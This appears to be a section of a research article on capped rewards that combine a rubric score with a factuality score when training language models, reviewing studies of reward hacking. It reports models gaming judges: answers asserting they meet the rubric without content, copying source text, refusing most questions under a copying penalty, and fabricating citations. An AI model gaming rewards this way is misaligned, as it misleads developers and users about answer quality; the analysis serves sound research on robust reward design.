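Answers that describe their own quality inflate T the most. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. They then applied reinforcement learning with a rubric. By step 600, 75.2% of the model's answers to scientific questions contained phrases about the rubric or about their own correctness.

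One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. One model's answer contained no derivation, although it stated that it presented one, and it ended with the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer 1.000 and gave another model's answer, which contained formulas, 0.648.

The cap makes this case worse. No source supports statements about the answer itself, so suppose the empty answer has F = 0 and the one with formulas has F = 1. At w = 0.3, the plain sum gives the empty answer 0.70 and the one with formulas 0.75. The capped reward gives them 0.70 and 0.65, so the empty answer scores higher. The plain sum ranks the two correctly whenever w is above 0.26, while the capped reward does so only when w is above 0.35.

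This exploit is fairly easy to detect. When the researchers regraded the flagged answers with the same judge, but told it to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For their final tests, they used a different judge, which had to quote the passage meeting each content criterion, and they checked that the quotations appeared in the answer.

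The exploit also depended on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. A second model learned to match the larger model's word-by-word predictions on its own drafts, instead of copying the larger model's finished answers. After the same reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of its answers contained the telltale phrases, and regrading lowered its score by just 0.005.

### When blocking one exploit encourages another

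The cap removes the reward for raising F above T, but training still favors higher rewards, so the model may learn a different exploit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with answer length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a reward model's scores and, in some runs, subtracted a length penalty.

The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Each setting had four runs, and those without the penalty stayed at the original confidence and accuracy, so the penalty almost certainly caused the decline. A plausible explanation is that shorter answers leave less room for hedging, and reward models tend to score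 confident answers higher.

A developer could easily miss such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, because the outcome depends on what the model writes after training. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in rewards and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

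The cap fits this pattern. Once F exceeds T, only a higher T raises the reward, and at the full rate instead of 1 − w. If naming concrete items is the easiest way to raise T, a model might switch from filler that is easy to support to filler that meets rubric criteria. The answers would be no better, but the cap would appear to work in a test that checked only for irrelevant citations.

No experiment has tested whether this happens. The comparison of reward formulas proposed earlier could test it if it also tracked features that the cap doesn't target, such as length, copied text, refusals and stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues advise repeating such a test with at least two starting models, because the same correction can work with one model and fail with another.

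### Copying from the sources

Exploits can also shift within the factuality score. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the share of sentences that the supplied passages supported. The model's own sentences were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied word for word, so copying raised F without making the model's own writing more reliable. If c is the share of copied sentences, then

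F = (support rate of own sentences) × (1 − c) + (support rate of copied sentences) × c

If the support rate is 90% for sentences a model writes itself and 98% for sentences it copies, then copying half its sentences instead of none raises F from 0.90 to 0.94.

The researchers then tried two common defences, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a penalty for copying. The checker accepts empty sentences based on the question alone. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

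| Training | F | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| F only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| F with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| F with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 |

The copying penalty reduced copying but led the model to decline most questions. If T were exact match, as in the earlier calculation, the cap would have removed much of the incentive for all of these exploits. In a long report whose F is still below T, copying would raise the reward even under the cap.

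Pham and colleagues had more success when they gave no credit to copied or empty sentences. Without the test for copying, the copied share was 33.3% instead of 22.2%. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate of the model's own sentences on one set of expert questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Human annotators confirmed the improvement on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, finding 24.8% of its sentences unsupported after this training, compared with 33.2% before. In a blind comparison of 75 pairs of answers, annotators also preferred the trained model's answer in 22 pairs and the original's in 12, with the rest tied.

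These tests miss some copying and filler. The copying test detects only matching runs of at least five words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. A filler claim about soil in a biography of a garden designer would also pass, because the question alone doesn't support it.

### Citation checkers that are too strict

F can also be wrong because the checker makes mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as checkers on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The pairs came from one long report on 25 topics, and the researchers had altered about 60% of the claims. Each checker decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. A human reviewed all the reference labels.

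The checkers were good at catching altered claims, rejecting about 86% of even the subtlest alterations. They erred mainly by rejecting good citations. According to human-reviewed labels, 79.3% of sources were relevant, but the checkers accepted only 42.9% to 72.0%. When judging whether sources supported claims, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores (0.67 and 0.65), but GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18.3% of supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 47.0%.

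That difference can determine whether an answer reaches the cap. If an answer has T = 0.6 and a true F of 0.9, and the checker accepts no unsupported claims, the first error rate gives a measured F of 0.74. This is above T, so the reward is 0.60. The second error rate gives a measured F of 0.48, which lowers the reward to 0.56. With this stricter checker, the answer is below its cap, so adding easily supported filler raises the reward again.

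A lenient checker causes the opposite problem. It can raise the measured F above T even when many claims lack support, and the capped reward then deducts nothing for those claims.

Leung and colleagues warn that overly strict checkers could teach models to hedge or to cite less, though they trained no models to test this. A model might also learn to stay close to the source's wording if checkers reject paraphrases more often than copies. The error rates may not apply to ordinary reports, since this report was deliberately difficult and only 18.4% of its claims had support.

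Paying for a bigger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Cost per decision varied 49-fold between the checkers, yet one of the cheapest, GPT-5-mini, was the most accurate at judging relevance. On support, the checkers' overall accuracy differed only within the margin of error.

### What the study of fabricated citations found

Invented citations can make both scores too high. The judge that sets T may rate an answer higher because of them, and F will miss them if it is computed without opening the links. In a preregistered study, Naboulsi asked twelve open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, which they had to answer from memory. A third of the questions had no correct citation.

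Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of the trained models' answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% under a neutral prompt to 73.7%. For the base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, partly because they often ignored the request. When a prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, the trained models' share was about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise.

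Naboulsi later added three models. Fabrication among trained models rose by about the same amount as before, but one of the four base models now also fabricated more when asked for sources. The finding about trained models is therefore more secure than the contrast with base models.

The study doesn't establish that rewards cause fabrication. Naboulsi predicted that further training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure but real works, where the incentive to invent is greatest, but it didn't. Most of the rise had also appeared by the end of the first stage of that training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. The odds of a fabrication were about 10 times the base models' after that stage and 17 times after the later ones. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because models that simply follow the instruction to cite would behave the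 same way.

The study also found that automatic checks of whether a work exists are unreliable. Lookups in five databases agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, because a missing entry can mean either that the work is invented or that the database doesn't cover it. If a reward counted every missing entry as unsupported, F would be too low for answers that cite obscure works, and a model might learn to cite only famous ones.

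### Scores on different scales

T and F can each be accurate and still not be comparable. Suppose F is usually above 0.9, because most claims in an ordinary answer have support, while T is usually near 0.5, because the rubrics are demanding. The capped term then equals T, so F can fall from 1.0 to 0.7 without lowering the reward, even though three in ten claims now lack support. With the plain sum at w = 0.3, the same drop would lower the reward by 0.09.

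Gaps of this size are realistic. Pham and colleagues tested 20 combinations of models and question sets, and across these the untrained models averaged 83.5% on F and 45.0% on coverage of the reference answer. If coverage were used as T, more than half the sentences in an average answer could be unsupported without reducing its reward. In the medical experiments of Ryu and colleagues, even the trained models covered less than 40% of the rubric.

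While F is above T, training on the capped reward is the same as training on T alone, which tends to make answers less factual. F would probably fall until it reached T, and the reward would discourage further decline only after that.

The developer can fix this by converting F to the scale of T with a fixed curve. To fit the curve, the developer could have people rate a few hundred answers for task quality and factual support on one common scale. Suppose the raters consider F = 0.7 as poor as T = 0.2, and F = 1.0 as good as T = 0.9. With a straight line between those points, an answer with T = 0.5 would get a reward of 0.50 at F = 1.0 and 0.41 at F = 0.7. The reward would still never exceed T, because the conversion doesn't change T.

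However, in this example the conversion more than doubles every error in F. It also puts more answers below the cap, so adding filler can raise the reward again. A curve fitted to answers from before training may also no longer suit the answers the model writes later, so the developer would have to collect new ratings from time to time.

Leung and colleagues recommend calibrating checkers against human-reviewed labels before training. Their results show why this is necessary, but nobody has measured how much calibration improves a model trained on a capped reward.

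### Noise in the two scores

Scores that are correct on average still vary from one grading to the next. In a plain sum, these random errors cancel out over many answers. A minimum picks whichever score happens to be lower, so it comes out too low on average. If T and F have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average of their minimum is

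true value − σ/√π, or about 0.56σ below the true value

The bias shrinks quickly as the true scores move apart. With σ = 0.1:

| True gap between F and T | Average shortfall of the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 |

The capped reward multiplies this shortfall by w, so at w = 0.3 an answer with equal scores loses about 0.017 on average. This loss is small, but it weakens the cap's guarantee that raising F above T earns nothing. If T and F are both 0.6, filler that raises F to 0.9 without lowering T adds nothing to the reward when the scores are exact, but adds nearly 0.017 on average when they are noisy, because a higher F is less likely to come out below T by chance. The same filler would add 0.09 under the plain sum, so the cap still removes most of the incentive to add it.

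Grading each answer several times and averaging the scores reduces the bias. Averaging four independent gradings halves the standard deviation and therefore the shortfall, but it takes four times as many calls to the judge. That could be hard to justify for a gain of under 0.01 in accuracy at w = 0.3.

### Separate judges for T and F

If one judge produces both scores, its errors in T and F are likely to go in the same direction. That makes the average shortfall smaller, but it also means a single weakness in the judge can raise both scores. For example, suppose an answer deserves 0.5 on each score, but the judge adds 0.2 for confident writing. At w = 0.3, the capped reward stays at 0.50 if only F is inflated, but rises to 0.64 if only T is inflated and to 0.70 if both are.

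*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some evidence that related judges miss the same faults. Among the physicians' criteria on which an unrelated judge failed the model's answers, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed about a quarter before training and nearly half afterward. A developer who tests a model with a judge related to the training judge would therefore underestimate the damage from training.

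Using separate judges can't fix a rubric that omits something important, and two unrelated models may still share a bias toward long or confident answers. But it lets a developer choose the best judge for each score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones. On citation support, however, Leung and colleagues found no clear advantage for expensive models. A developer who can afford only one strong judge should probably use it for T, because an error in T affects the capped reward at least as much as it affects the plain sum.
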